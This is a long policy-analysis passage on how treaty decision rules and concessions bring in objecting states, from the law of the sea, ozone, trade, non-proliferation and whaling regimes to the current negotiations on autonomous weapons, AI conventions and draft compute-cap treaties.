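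Foreign donors gave $761 million in 2024 for work on mines, including clearance, and the landmine treaty gives its members a right to seek such help. Bernauer and colleagues found that assistance was associated with much higher ratification of environmental treaties. Its effect on ratification of the landmine treaty is less clear, because a poor country can get help without joining, as Syria does for its mine victims.

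The route also needed states willing to organise it. Canada and Norway had diplomats, money and good relations with both the campaigners and the American alliance. They set a deadline, insisted on the central ban and compromised on joint operations, where refusing might have lost them important members. They could also proceed without American approval because no part of the treaty depended on American mines. Supporters of the nuclear weapons ban later used a similar approach, but the states that had nuclear weapons considered them vital, and none of those states joined.

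## Whether states that objected can be brought in later

The states that voted against the test ban, the criminal court and the Arms Trade Treaty have nearly all stayed out, and so have the main producers of landmines. But supporters of those treaties offered these states little after the vote. In other negotiations, the parties later rewrote the disputed terms, paid objectors to join, or made it more expensive to stay out. Some objectors joined an unchanged treaty after their own circumstances changed.

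### Rewriting the seabed chapter

The UN conference on the law of the sea spent nine years on a single treaty covering territorial waters, navigation, fishing, pollution and seabed mining. Delegates negotiated it as a package, with a vote only as a last resort. Treves explains in *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* that each state was meant to accept provisions it disliked in return for others it wanted.

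By 1981 the states negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea agreed on most of the text. The main exception was Part XI, on minerals on the ocean floor beyond any state's jurisdiction. Part XI created an International Seabed Authority, with an assembly in which each party had one vote, and a mining company called the Enterprise. The new Reagan administration wanted major changes to this part and did not get them.

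On 30 April 1982 the United States itself requested a vote. The conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions, according to the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *Report on the Participation by the IOC Representative in the Eleventh Session* (1982). The United States could hardly have expected to win, but the vote showed which of its allies had doubts. In a note attached to Clark's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Secretary of State Alexander Haig called the abstentions of West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands a favourable sign for a separate mining agreement that the United States wanted with other industrialised countries.

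The other three opponents were Israel, Turkey and Venezuela. Israel objected because the convention gave standing to the Palestine Liberation Organization, according to JTA's *Israel and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea*. Turkey and Venezuela had maritime boundary disputes with their neighbours. The convention does not allow reservations on such points, so neither could exempt itself from the rules it opposed if it joined.

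For the next twelve years the industrialised countries stayed out of the convention. In July 1994, the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994) counted 61 ratifications, almost all by developing countries. The convention needed 60 to enter into force, so it was about to create a seabed authority without most of the states that had the money and technology to mine.

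The UN secretary-general had begun informal talks on Part XI in July 1990. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* describes fifteen meetings on nine disputed issues. Participants soon dropped one of the nine, the environment, because it was no longer controversial. They left the hardest issues, decision-making and the Enterprise, until the end. The sixtieth ratification, in November 1993, gave them a deadline, because the convention would take effect a year later whether or not they had finished.

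The General Assembly adopted the resulting agreement on 28 July 1994. *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* (Oxman, 1994) compares the agreement's terms with the Reagan administration's objections.

| American objection to the 1982 text | What the 1994 agreement did |
|---|---|
| No guaranteed seat on the Authority's 36-member Council | Reserved a seat for the state with the largest economy when the convention took effect, which was the United States |
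| Too little influence over the Council's decisions | Let any three states in either of two four-member groups, both likely to be under industrialised countries' control, block most decisions |
| Limits on how much miners could produce | Removed them |
| Companies had to share their technology | Replaced this with a general duty to cooperate |
| States had to help finance the Enterprise | Removed the duty |
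| A later conference could impose amendments on states that had not agreed to them | Removed that power |

Several of these objections reflected a fear of losing later votes, which also seems to have kept players out of coalitions at Waseda. The objecting states had lost their veto over the text with the 1982 vote, but in 1994 they obtained a veto over most of what the new body would do.

The developing countries gave up most of what they had won on seabed mining, but by then it was worth less to them. Companies no longer expected to mine the deep seabed commercially before the twenty-first century, and many governments had moved towards market economics since 1982. The rest of the convention stayed as it was.

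The negotiators also had to avoid creating two sets of rules, one for early parties and another for latecomers. The 1994 agreement overrides the convention wherever they conflict, and any state that has joined the convention since then has automatically accepted both. Early parties could accept the agreement by signing it and then not objecting for a year. Seventeen accepted it this way on 28 July 1995. Another seventeen early parties have still not accepted it, according to the United Nations' *Chronological lists of ratifications of, accessions and successions to the Convention*.

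The same lists show that the convention had 63 parties just before the agreement, after more than eleven years. It had 109 by the end of 1996 and 172 by February 2026. The 17 states that abstained in 1982 all joined, but only after the agreement, counting the successors of those that broke up or merged. Germany joined first, in October 1994, Italy in 1995, Russia and Britain in 1997, and Thailand last, in 2011.

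A state's vote in 1982 was still a poor guide to when it would join. France and Japan voted for the convention but also waited until 1996 to join. The end of the Cold War and weaker prospects for mining might have brought some of these states in anyway, but membership jumped straight after the agreement, which suggests that the new terms mattered.

The United States signed the agreement the day after its adoption but has never joined either it or the convention. President Clinton sent both to the Senate in October 1994. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on the Law of the Sea* (2007) says the new terms met the objections of the United States and other industrialised countries, and notes that most NATO members joined only after the agreement. The committee recommended approval unanimously in 2004 and again, with some members dissenting, in 2007, but the full Senate has never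 voted. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, just enough to block approval.

The United States has been able to wait because it gets much of what it wants from the convention without joining. Haig told Reagan that the country had lost nothing outside the seabed provisions. In 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would follow the convention's rules on navigation, which he regarded mostly as existing law.

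The United States also has its own law on seabed mining, passed in 1980. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, reports in *U.S. Interest in Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2026) that a federal agency has used this law to license American companies, and that in January 2026 the agency allowed companies to combine their applications for exploration and mining. Such licences have no secure international recognition, which gives mining companies a reason to want the United States to join. But the Authority had not finished its mining rules by March 2026, so membership does not yet offer companies a settled way to start commercial mining.

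### Money and trade limits in the ozone treaty

China and India did not join the 1987 Montreal Protocol at first. They used few ozone-depleting chemicals per person, but both expected demand for refrigerators to grow quickly, which could have cancelled out much of other countries' cuts. The parties made it more expensive to stay out, then offered money for joining.

Article 4 of the *Montreal Protocol* (1987) required members to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force, or by the start of 1990. It also provided for later bans on exporting the chemicals to non-parties and on importing products that contained them. According to a government note by the Global Atmosphere Division, a non-party could avoid these bans by showing that it was fully complying with the controls. The trade limits therefore targeted countries that kept using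 the chemicals freely, whatever their reason for staying out.

China and India would have to pay for substitutes, and restricting trade would not help them do that. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* records that 42 non-parties, including China and India, attended the parties' June 1990 meeting in London. There the parties created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, with a first three-year budget of $160 million and another $80 million if China and India joined the protocol. They also promised to help transfer the replacement technology. Developing countries already had ten more years than industrialised ones to make most of the cuts.

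China joined the Montreal Protocol in June 1991 and India in June 1992. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, credits the treaty's success to the negotiations that produced the fund and the guidelines on technology. The dates fit this explanation, but the trade restrictions began in the same years and could also explain them. Both probably contributed, since a country facing a loss of trade would still have found it easier to join if someone else paid for its new equipment.

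The money did not always arrive on time. At the parties' fourth meeting, in 1992, a speaker complained that a great many countries had not paid their contributions, according to UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties*. In London, developing countries had insisted on wording that made their ability to comply depend on the promised money and technology, which gave them some protection if donors stopped paying after they had joined.

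Late joiners also accepted an unusually strong majority rule. The parties can speed up the phase-out of any chemical the treaty already covers by adopting an "adjustment". They must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt the adjustment, which binds every party, including those that voted against it. In the 1987 text, that majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. The London meeting replaced this condition with separate majorities among developing countries and among the other parties.

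Neither group can therefore impose an adjustment on the other, much as the blocking groups in the Seabed Authority protect industrialised countries. Covering a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. But the trade limits still affect parties that do not ratify. A party that did not ratify the London amendment, for example, counted as a non-party for the chemicals that amendment added.

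An outvoted party could leave the treaty, but it would then face trade restrictions. In terms of Maggi and Morelli's model, these restrictions make refusing to comply less attractive and so make majority voting easier to sustain. At Copenhagen in 1992 the parties used an adjustment to move the end of CFC production in industrialised countries from 2000 to 1996. They have so far made every adjustment by consensus. Every UN member state is now a party.

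### Ending the old trade agreement

The Uruguay Round of trade talks ran from 1986 to 1994 under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty. The United States and the European Community wanted new rules on services, patents and copyright, which many developing countries resisted. These countries could normally refuse new obligations and keep their existing trading rights, because an amendment to GATT bound only the members that accepted it. The previous round, which ended in 1979, had produced optional codes, and most developing countries stayed out of most of them.

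Richard Steinberg, a legal scholar, described in a 2002 article how the United States and the European Community, the two largest markets, removed that option. By 1990 they had settled on a plan that American officials called "the power play". They would put every result of the round into one package, accept it, and leave the 1947 agreement. They would then owe that agreement's trading rights only to states that had also accepted the package. A country that refused would no longer be guaranteed the same low tariffs as other countries on its exports to the two markets.

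The talks still ended in consensus. Any developing country could have objected, but none could keep the two largest markets in the old agreement. Hovi and Sprinz showed that a veto protects states that prefer the existing arrangement. Here the veto lost much of its value because the most powerful members could leave that arrangement.

GATT members responded quickly. The World Trade Organization began work on 1 January 1995 with 75 of them and the European Community, and another 52 had joined by the spring of 1997, leaving almost none outside. In return, developing countries received a commitment from industrialised countries to phase out their textile quotas over ten years, and had until 2000 to apply most of the rules on intellectual property. The poorest had until 2006, a deadline that members later extended.

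Some governments had other reasons to join. Many developing countries were already opening their economies, and the new organisation gave them a stronger way to challenge larger states' trade measures. Steinberg's account is most convincing on why so few governments waited to join, as many had after 1979. A state that preferred the old rules could no longer trade under them in its most important markets.

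The power play got the reluctant states in, but it did not end their opposition to the rules. Developing countries soon complained about the cost of carrying out the package and became more willing to block new talks. The next round began in 2001 and never reached a full agreement. Resentment over the previous round can explain at most part of that failure, because there were other problems, including disputes over farm subsidies.

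### Two nuclear powers change their minds

The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, did not change its terms or offer a payment to attract France and China. France had refused to take its seat in the committee that negotiated the treaty, and it abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the text. It said it would not sign but would behave as if it had. The government in Beijing did not yet hold China's seat at the UN, so it had no say. It denounced the treaty as a way for the United States and the Soviet Union to keep their advantage.

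China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992 and France in August, 24 years after it opened for signature. About 140 other states had joined by 1990. The Cold War had ended, and inspectors had found a secret weapons programme in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, which made the spread of nuclear weapons look like a more immediate danger. France announced in June 1991 that it would join, which would have left China as the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers outside the treaty. China announced two months later that it would join too. Joining also allowed both states to take part in the 1995 decision on whether to extend the treaty, which was open only to parties.

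Joining required little of France and China because they could keep their arsenals. The treaty counts a state as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and both had. South Africa had to give up its bombs before it joined in 1991. India, Israel and Pakistan would also have to give up theirs, and none of them has joined.

In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology exempted India from their rule against supplying countries that do not accept full international inspections. This gave India the civilian trade it had wanted for decades while letting it keep its weapons. The exporters wanted closer oversight of India's civilian reactors, among other things, but the exemption also weakened one of the few practical reasons for India to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The ozone treaty, by contrast, gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade with those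 that stayed outside and did not comply.

### Exemptions for whaling states

An outvoted state can sometimes stay in a treaty by exempting itself from the decision it opposed. The International Whaling Commission sets catch limits by a three-quarters majority. Under its 1946 convention, a member that objects to a new limit within 90 days is not bound by it. In July 1982 the commission voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to stop commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Norway, Iceland and Japan were among the opponents, and each then took a different course.

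Norway kept its objection, stopped commercial whaling for a few years, and resumed in 1993. It has remained a member of the commission, which kept Norwegian scientists and data within its system but gave up the power to stop Norway's hunt.

Iceland did not object in time, so the ban applied to it. It left in 1992 and tried to return in 2001 with a reservation against the ban, but the other members refused to accept it. The next year they accepted it by 19 votes to 18. Iceland promised not to resume commercial whaling before 2006, and it resumed in October 2006. By leaving and rejoining, Iceland gained the exemption that Norway had kept all along. If every member could do this, no decision of the commission would be secure, which may be why almost half of those voting opposed Iceland's return.

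Japan objected at first, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to fishing grounds in American waters. It continued to catch whales under a clause that allows whaling for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's main Antarctic programme did not qualify. In September 2018 the commission voted 41 to 27 against Japan's proposal to lift the ban and make the commission's rules easier to change. Japan left the commission on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day.

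Japan also stopped hunting in the Antarctic when it left, because it could no longer rely on the research clause. It now hunts only in its own waters. Its exit therefore had mixed results for opponents of whaling, who lost a member that had never accepted the ban in practice but saw the end of the Antarctic hunt, which years of votes had failed to bring about.

### Leverage, delay and price

| Latecomers | Time until they joined | Main source of pressure | What existing parties gave up |
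|---|---|---|---|
| The 17 states that abstained on the law of the sea | 12 to 29 years after the vote | Their money and mining technology | Most of their gains on seabed mining |
| China and India, ozone treaty | Just under 4 and 5 years after adoption | Trade limits on one side, fast-growing demand on the other | Money and technology |
| Reluctant GATT members | Less than 3 years after signature | Access to the American and European markets | Textile quotas and some delay |
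| France and China, Non-Proliferation Treaty | 24 years after it opened | Few other major powers left outside | Nothing in the text |
| Iceland, whaling commission | 10 years after leaving | Its ability to hunt outside the commission | The ban, as far as Iceland was concerned |

States joined fastest where existing members could withhold something valuable, as in Barrett and Dannenberg's trade experiment. In trade, the parties who wanted the new rules also controlled the markets that reluctant states needed. In the ozone case, members could restrict trade, but China and India could do great damage if they stayed out, so the members had to pay as well.

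The United States was in a stronger position on the law of the sea. Other states could not easily deny it freedom of navigation, and they wanted its money for the new institutions. They rewrote the treaty largely to meet its objections. The United States still did not ratify it, but the concessions satisfied other industrialised countries that did join.

Existing members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made no concessions in the text while they waited for circumstances to change, but the wait lasted 24 years. Waiting may be acceptable if the outsider mostly follows the rules in the meantime, as France said it would. It is much less useful when the treaty is meant to prevent something an outsider could do within a few years.

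These are also well-known cases, and accessions are easier to notice than failures, so the table does not show how likely a typical objector is to be brought in. It is more useful for comparing what different methods required and how long they took.

### Whether early exclusion hardens opposition

China had no part in negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty and attacked it for years, but eventually joined on the original terms. This is evidence against the view that being shut out or outvoted makes a government more hostile to a treaty, so that it refuses terms it would once have accepted.

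The General Assembly vote of 1968 is also evidence that losing a vote does not generally harden a state's opposition. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but all four joined between 1990 and 2002. None had nuclear weapons to give up. In the four later votes on arms control and the criminal court, only one of the ten opponents joined. The contrast suggests that what a state would have to give up matters more than whether it lost the vote.

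Russia's record on the law of the sea fits this too. The Soviet Union abstained in 1982 because it thought the rules for companies that had already invested in seabed mining favoured the United States. Russia abstained on the 1994 agreement for the same reason, according to Oxman, but joined less than three years later. Six other states abstained in 1994, as the United Nations' *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) records, and three of them, Nicaragua, Panama and Thailand, have since become parties.

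Turkey and Venezuela have stayed out, and their opposition has hardly changed. In November 1999 Turkey cast the only vote against a resolution urging states to join the convention, while Venezuela abstained, according to the United Nations' *Assembly Seeks Universal Adherence to Sea Law Convention* (1999). The 1994 agreement dealt with mining and did not address their boundary disputes. Those disputes explain their refusal more easily than resentment at losing the 1982 vote does.

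The American refusal looks more like hardening, because the country still did not join after the 1994 agreement met the objections its government had listed. But successive presidents became more favourable to the convention. In 1982 the Reagan administration had said that the Senate would approve a treaty that met its demands, but it had an interest in saying so during a negotiation, and nobody could test the claim. Republicans won control of the Senate a month after Clinton submitted the new terms, and the new chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, Jesse Helms, opposed the convention and held no hearings. Other senators later objected to giving any international body authority over American mining, which no change to the Council's voting rules could have resolved.

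If the parties had made the same concessions in 1982, the United States might have joined, or it might have signed and then failed to ratify, as it did with the Kyoto Protocol. The delay still carried a risk, because a government willing to accept a compromise may no longer be able to win its legislature's approval twelve years later.

Repeated defeats inside an organisation may do more harm than one defeat at the start. Japan spent more than thirty years in a commission whose majority opposed its whaling, and announced that it would leave three months after losing a vote in 2018. Norway, like Japan, lost the 1982 vote on the whaling ban, but it had less reason to leave because its objection meant the ban never applied to it. The comparison is imperfect because Norway hunted near its own coast, while Japan also wanted to hunt in the Antarctic.

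## What AI negotiations have shown so far

No international agreement on AI is old enough to show whether states that opposed it will join later. But the talks on autonomous weapons have gone on long enough to show how a consensus rule works when some of the states developing a technology don't want it regulated. Governments have also discussed AI in the Council of Europe, in the UN General Assembly and, since September 2026, in a dialogue between the United States and China. Each uses a different decision rule.

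### Autonomous weapons under a consensus rule

*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a working draft by a group of government experts, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. States have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the consensus forum that supporters of the landmine and cluster munitions bans eventually left. The convention's 128 parties add rules by adopting protocols on particular weapons, most recently in 2003.

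The forum's review conference in December 2021 ended without binding controls, as Klare (2022) reported in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. Amnesty International UK blamed Russia and the United States, and said campaigners were already considering a separate process. Governments kept talking in the same forum instead. In 2023 they gave the expert group its first three-year mandate and asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

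The group took until 4 September 2026 to adopt its final report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. Its draft had warned that nothing had reached consensus until everything had, so an objection to one paragraph could reopen all the others. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the final report significantly watered down, but also says that a record number of states now support negotiating binding rules. The group's report did not require the weapons to be traceable, predictable or reliable, according to Head Topics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, which reproduces an article by the German technology site heise.

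### What the General Assembly votes measured

The General Assembly can vote on autonomous weapons, but it cannot order the Geneva forum to negotiate. The last row of the table shows a vote in the Assembly's First Committee, where all members can vote on disarmament questions before the full Assembly does.

| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | In favour |
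| Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | In favour |
| Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

The resolutions became more demanding. The 2023 resolution asked the secretary-general for a report, while the October 2026 resolution called on the Geneva forum to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold's articles are the most detailed public account of the talks, but he is not neutral, since he works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty.

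The resolution calls for negotiations on an instrument but does not require that instrument to be binding or to prohibit anything. A government that prefers voluntary guidelines could therefore have voted for it, so the heise article's headline that 163 states want a ban goes too far.

Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the abstainers, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. Supporters had 97 per cent of the votes cast for or against, far more than a two-thirds rule requires, but they did not include the states most likely to build autonomous weapons in large numbers.

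The American position changed between the 2024 and 2025 votes, after a change of president. The earlier resolutions called for less than the 2026 text, so the United States might have opposed that text under any government. Even so, a majority can lose a supporter while it waits for consensus.

### Five days in Geneva

The review conference that opened on 16 November 2026 had to decide what would follow the expert group's report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 30 days spread over 2027 and 2028. The United States wanted a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument.

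Delegates could not start on any of this because Russia blocked the agenda, objecting to observers taking part in the debate. Two meetings on existing protocols had ended the previous week without adopting their agendas for the same reason. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia mainly wanted to restrict the European Union, which had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Under Russia's terms, observers could speak only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner", and any party could stop the whole segment by complaining. Ireland called this a prospective veto over what observers said.

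The United States and Britain also criticised the Russian conditions, although both agreed with Russia in opposing binding rules on the weapons. In a forum that settles procedure by majority, the critics could probably have outvoted Russia quickly, much as climate negotiators upheld a chair's ruling by a show of hands in 2013. Løvold says the weapons convention has no such remedy. Delegates moved into closed informal meetings for much of the week, so Russia largely succeeded in keeping the observers out.

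Schialer's proposal at first had clear majority support, and a dozen states backed a one-year deadline. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text then changed. By Thursday evening, its operative parts were all in square brackets. Friday's draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand, which would mostly restate existing law. During the night, supporters accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, at first with a presumption that it would be a protocol and then without that presumption.

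At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft mandate for the expert group on autonomous weapons still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The adopted mandate gives the group two years to develop an instrument by consensus and recommend its legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A binding protocol remains possible but would need another consensus decision.

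### Who was blocking

In all the accounts, Russia did most of the visible blocking. *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, an AFP report carried by Head Topics, cites an unnamed diplomat who said that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. Brazil's ambassador told reporters that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said "some delegations" objected to the word "negotiate". CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel.

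These reports are compatible if the United States was willing to accept the word "negotiate" as long as nothing committed it to binding rules. Under consensus, a state that dislikes a text can also keep quiet while another state objects and takes the blame. A vote would have forced governments to take a position, as it did in New York, although China avoided this there by abstaining. A French researcher quoted by The Straits Times describes China's position as one of "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

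European governments were less united than the majority's size suggests. Ireland, Austria and Belgium sponsored the one-year plan. Germany's foreign ministry told heise that it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol if all members could accept it, but would not rule out supporting a different mandate. Another aggregated report, Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, says France was seeking support for a mix of binding and non-binding measures. One of the overnight drafts closely resembled that mix. If both reports are accurate, two of Europe's largest military powers had signalled before the talks ended that they could accept less than a treaty.

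### How much the mandate advanced

The two senior officials at the conference, Thöni and the UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement", while campaigners called it watered down. The previous mandates help to judge between these views. The 2021 conference told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Under the 2023 mandate, they were to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging its nature (United Nations, 2025).

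In five years the task has gone from possible measures to the elements of an instrument, and then to an instrument. That is progress, but the verb agreed in 2026 had already appeared in 2021, and the instrument's legal status is still unsettled. The new mandate ends in 2028, although the United States had wanted five years. A state could again withhold consensus then.

The dispute over autonomous weapons also kept the conference from carrying out its five-yearly review of the existing protocols on other weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Russia's veto over the agenda therefore gave it leverage over states that cared about those protocols, whatever they thought about AI.

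The majority made large concessions, but these did not produce a text that Russia could join, as concessions in a finished treaty might have. Supporters may have thought that two more years of talks were better than none. Brazil's ambassador had said that delegates could not leave empty-handed.

### The case for leaving the forum

Before the conference, the Norwegian Red Cross had urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process modelled on the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. Georgia Hinds, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told heise that it was wrong to require every state to agree before negotiations could start. She argued that disarmament treaties create a stigma that affects exports and industry outside their member states. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, an internet governance specialist who watched the talks, expected little to change while the leading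 AI powers believed they could win the race for autonomous weapons.

The long halt in the recorded trade in landmines supports part of Hinds's argument. But many armies saw little use for mines, whereas governments expect autonomous weapons to become more useful. The Straits Times reports that armies want AI to help them find and strike targets faster and more accurately. A state whose enemy had autonomous weapons would have a stronger reason to stay out of a ban or leave one.

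Supporters have somewhat more to start from than Canada had in 1996. They could take the expert group's agreed elements to a new conference, convened either by the General Assembly, as for the nuclear weapons ban, or by willing states. They would first have to decide whether to restore what they had conceded to reach consensus on those elements.

They also need a host, as Norway was for cluster munitions, and no government appears to have made a similar offer on autonomous weapons since 21 November. The new mandate may be one reason, because it gives hesitant governments, including Germany, grounds to wait until 2028. A complete collapse of the talks might have pushed some of them towards another forum. According to the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Nakamitsu wanted states to start work on the new mandate within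 days.

### Concessions without a veto in the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has produced the first binding international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention requires parties to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. A committee drafted it between 2022 and 2024. Eleven non-member states took part, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, but China did not.

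Non-members of the Council of Europe had no vote on its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the 46 members and can adopt a convention by a two-thirds majority, adopted it on 17 May 2024. The United States still had considerable influence on the text, because the Europeans wanted the treaty to reach beyond Europe and to have the country with the leading AI companies as a party.

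The main dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The United States, with some support from Britain, Canada and Japan, wanted the obligations to cover public bodies and let each state decide whether to extend them to private companies. The European Union, which was passing its own law on AI companies, wanted private companies covered. Under the compromise in Article 3, parties must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a party must address the risks, but it may choose between applying the treaty's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare its choice.

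This is close to Gilligan's idea of giving reluctant states different obligations. The concession did not lower European standards, because the European Union can apply the full rules to companies whatever the United States does. But it left a government free to use fairly weak measures to meet its duty regarding companies, which produce most advanced AI systems.

The treaty requires even less on security. National defence is outside its scope, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. Several European governments, as well as the United States, wanted to keep security out of the treaty, and the European Union's AI law has a similar exemption.

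The convention had ten signatories on the first day, 5 September 2024: Andorra, Britain, the European Union, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino and the United States. Canada, Japan and Switzerland signed in 2025, but a year after the convention's adoption no signatory had ratified it. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council of Europe members, so the United States cannot delay it by declining to ratify.

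The concessions secured an American signature, but from the Biden administration in its last months. A year later, the Trump administration told the UN Security Council that it rejected attempts by international bodies to establish centralised control over AI. As with the Kyoto Protocol and the Arms Trade Treaty, negotiators made concessions to the United States without knowing whether a later government would support the treaty. The flexible clause may also have helped to bring in Japan and Canada, in which case the negotiators lost less this time.

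### Outvoting the United States on a scientific panel

The General Assembly has chosen a much shallower form of cooperation. In September 2024 its members agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as part of a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. Russia tried to amend the pact at the last moment. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment, then adopted the pact without a vote. The majority at the Rome conference had also blocked amendments by voting not to consider them.

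On 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted the detailed rules for the panel and the Dialogue, again without a vote. The panel has forty experts who serve in a personal capacity and write reports that may not prescribe policy. Both bodies deal only with non-military uses of AI. The resolution set the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The planned result is a summary by the co-chairs, so neither meeting can impose obligations.

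The agreement broke down over appointments. In February 2026 the United States called for a vote on the secretary-general's list of experts and lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China voted for the list. The United States argued that the panel went beyond the UN's proper role.

Losing the vote had little practical effect on the United States. American scientists sit on the panel because membership does not depend on a government's approval, and the panel's reports do not bind any state. A consensus rule would have let one government stop the appointments, and in this case voting prevented that with almost no downside. The panel could do its work without American consent, but it would still need information about advanced systems, and American companies hold much of that information.

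### Two governments and no majority

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China, in its statement a day later, called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. The announcement committed neither country to limits on AI.

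In a bilateral negotiation, a veto and the right not to join have the same effect under any voting rule, because there is no agreement unless both sides accept it. The advantage is that neither government has to make concessions to states that may never take part, and the two countries have more computing power for AI than all the others. However, other states depend on what these two governments choose to discuss.

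An earlier agreement suggests that the results may be limited. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was useful and addressed an obvious danger, but it came without inspections or a treaty and probably required neither military to change its plans.

### Four forums compared

| Forum | Decision rule | Taking part | Obligations so far | Leading AI states |
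|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons talks | Consensus, in practice even on the agenda | 128 parties | None new | United States and China are both parties |
| Council of Europe convention | Two-thirds vote available to members | 46 members, the EU and 11 other states in the drafting | Binding, but flexible on companies and with security exempt | United States signed, China absent |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Majority vote available | All 193 UN members | None | China supported the appointments, the United States opposed them |
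| US–China dialogue | Agreement of both | Two states | None announced | Both |

The deepest of these texts came from a group that already shared many laws and values, so the group's decision rule doesn't fully explain its depth. The rule explains more in the case of the UN panel, where one government objected to the appointments and was outvoted. But the Assembly was only deciding who would write reports. Under the same rule, the weapons talks would have produced a negotiating mandate in November, and quite possibly a treaty that the main producers refused to join.

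The Council of Europe's experience also limits what reformers can expect from abolishing a veto. The United States had no vote there and still obtained a weaker clause on companies, because other governments valued its participation. Negotiators who consider a state indispensable will bargain with it under any rule, but being able to call a vote lets them decide when to stop.

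## Decision rules in draft treaties to cap training compute

None of the AI talks described so far concerns a cap on training compute, and the detailed proposals for one come from researchers and campaigners. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) admit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that governments lack the political will to adopt their plan. But a complete draft treaty has to specify who decides what, so these drafts show how a cap might work under different decision rules.

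### A cap run by two governments

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants governments to stop the development of artificial superintelligence. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is.

The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The ban is strict by current standards, since 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Parties could keep using those models, but no further training run on any of them could exceed 10^23 FLOP.

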